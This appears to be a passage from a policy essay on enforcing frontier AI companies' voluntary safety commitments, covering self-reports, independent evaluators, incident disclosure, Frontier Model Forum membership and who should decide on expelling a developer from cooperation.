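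Someone has to check whether companies keep their commitments. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies report what they did to keep a commitment six months after making it. Before the Paris summit, OpenAI published a similar account of its voluntary commitments, describing its own tests, safeguards and work with outside experts (OpenAI, 2025). A company has an incentive to make such an account flattering. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) proposes that an outside reviewer assess whether a company follows its framework, and notes that Anthropic and the technology company G42 had already promised to commission such reviews.

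An evaluator is of little use if the company can replace it with a more lenient one. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, so an evaluator that insists on publishing an embarrassing finding may itself be excluded by losing its access. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has proposed rules that would bar evaluators from having financial ties to the developer, with a rating and assignment system to prevent companies from shopping for the most lenient one. The accord contains no similar rules. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the agreement establishes no common auditor and no single method of testing.

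Anthropic's proposal would also require developers to report serious security incidents to a government agency within 15 days. But if partners exclude every company that discloses an incident, the companies with the cleanest records will be those that hide the most. It would be better to treat a promptly reported incident as an ordinary accident and to exclude only companies that conceal incidents or let the same one happen again. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI were all able to sign the accord after their disclosures, so the accord at least did not discourage further disclosure.

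Finally, members of an agreement need something they can withhold. When Wang and colleagues scored the companies, the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, had the six highest scores, averaging 74 per cent compared with 41 per cent for the other ten. Membership may have helped them, or the Forum may have attracted companies that were already doing more. The Forum publishes technical reports on how to carry out safety commitments, but anyone can read them, so an expelled company would not lose access. Tests of one another's models and confidential warnings about attacks would give companies a stronger reason to belong.

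Competitors should probably not decide alone who loses the benefits of cooperation. The medical societies that Kessel studied expelled doctors associated with price cutting, and large AI developers might have similar reasons to expel a cheaper rival. An outside body with a published standard could decide instead. It would still have to choose carefully what to take away, because a developer that no longer receives warnings about dangerous failures is more likely to repeat them. Excluding the developer from joint research or a shared testing programme would be safer than withholding urgent warnings.
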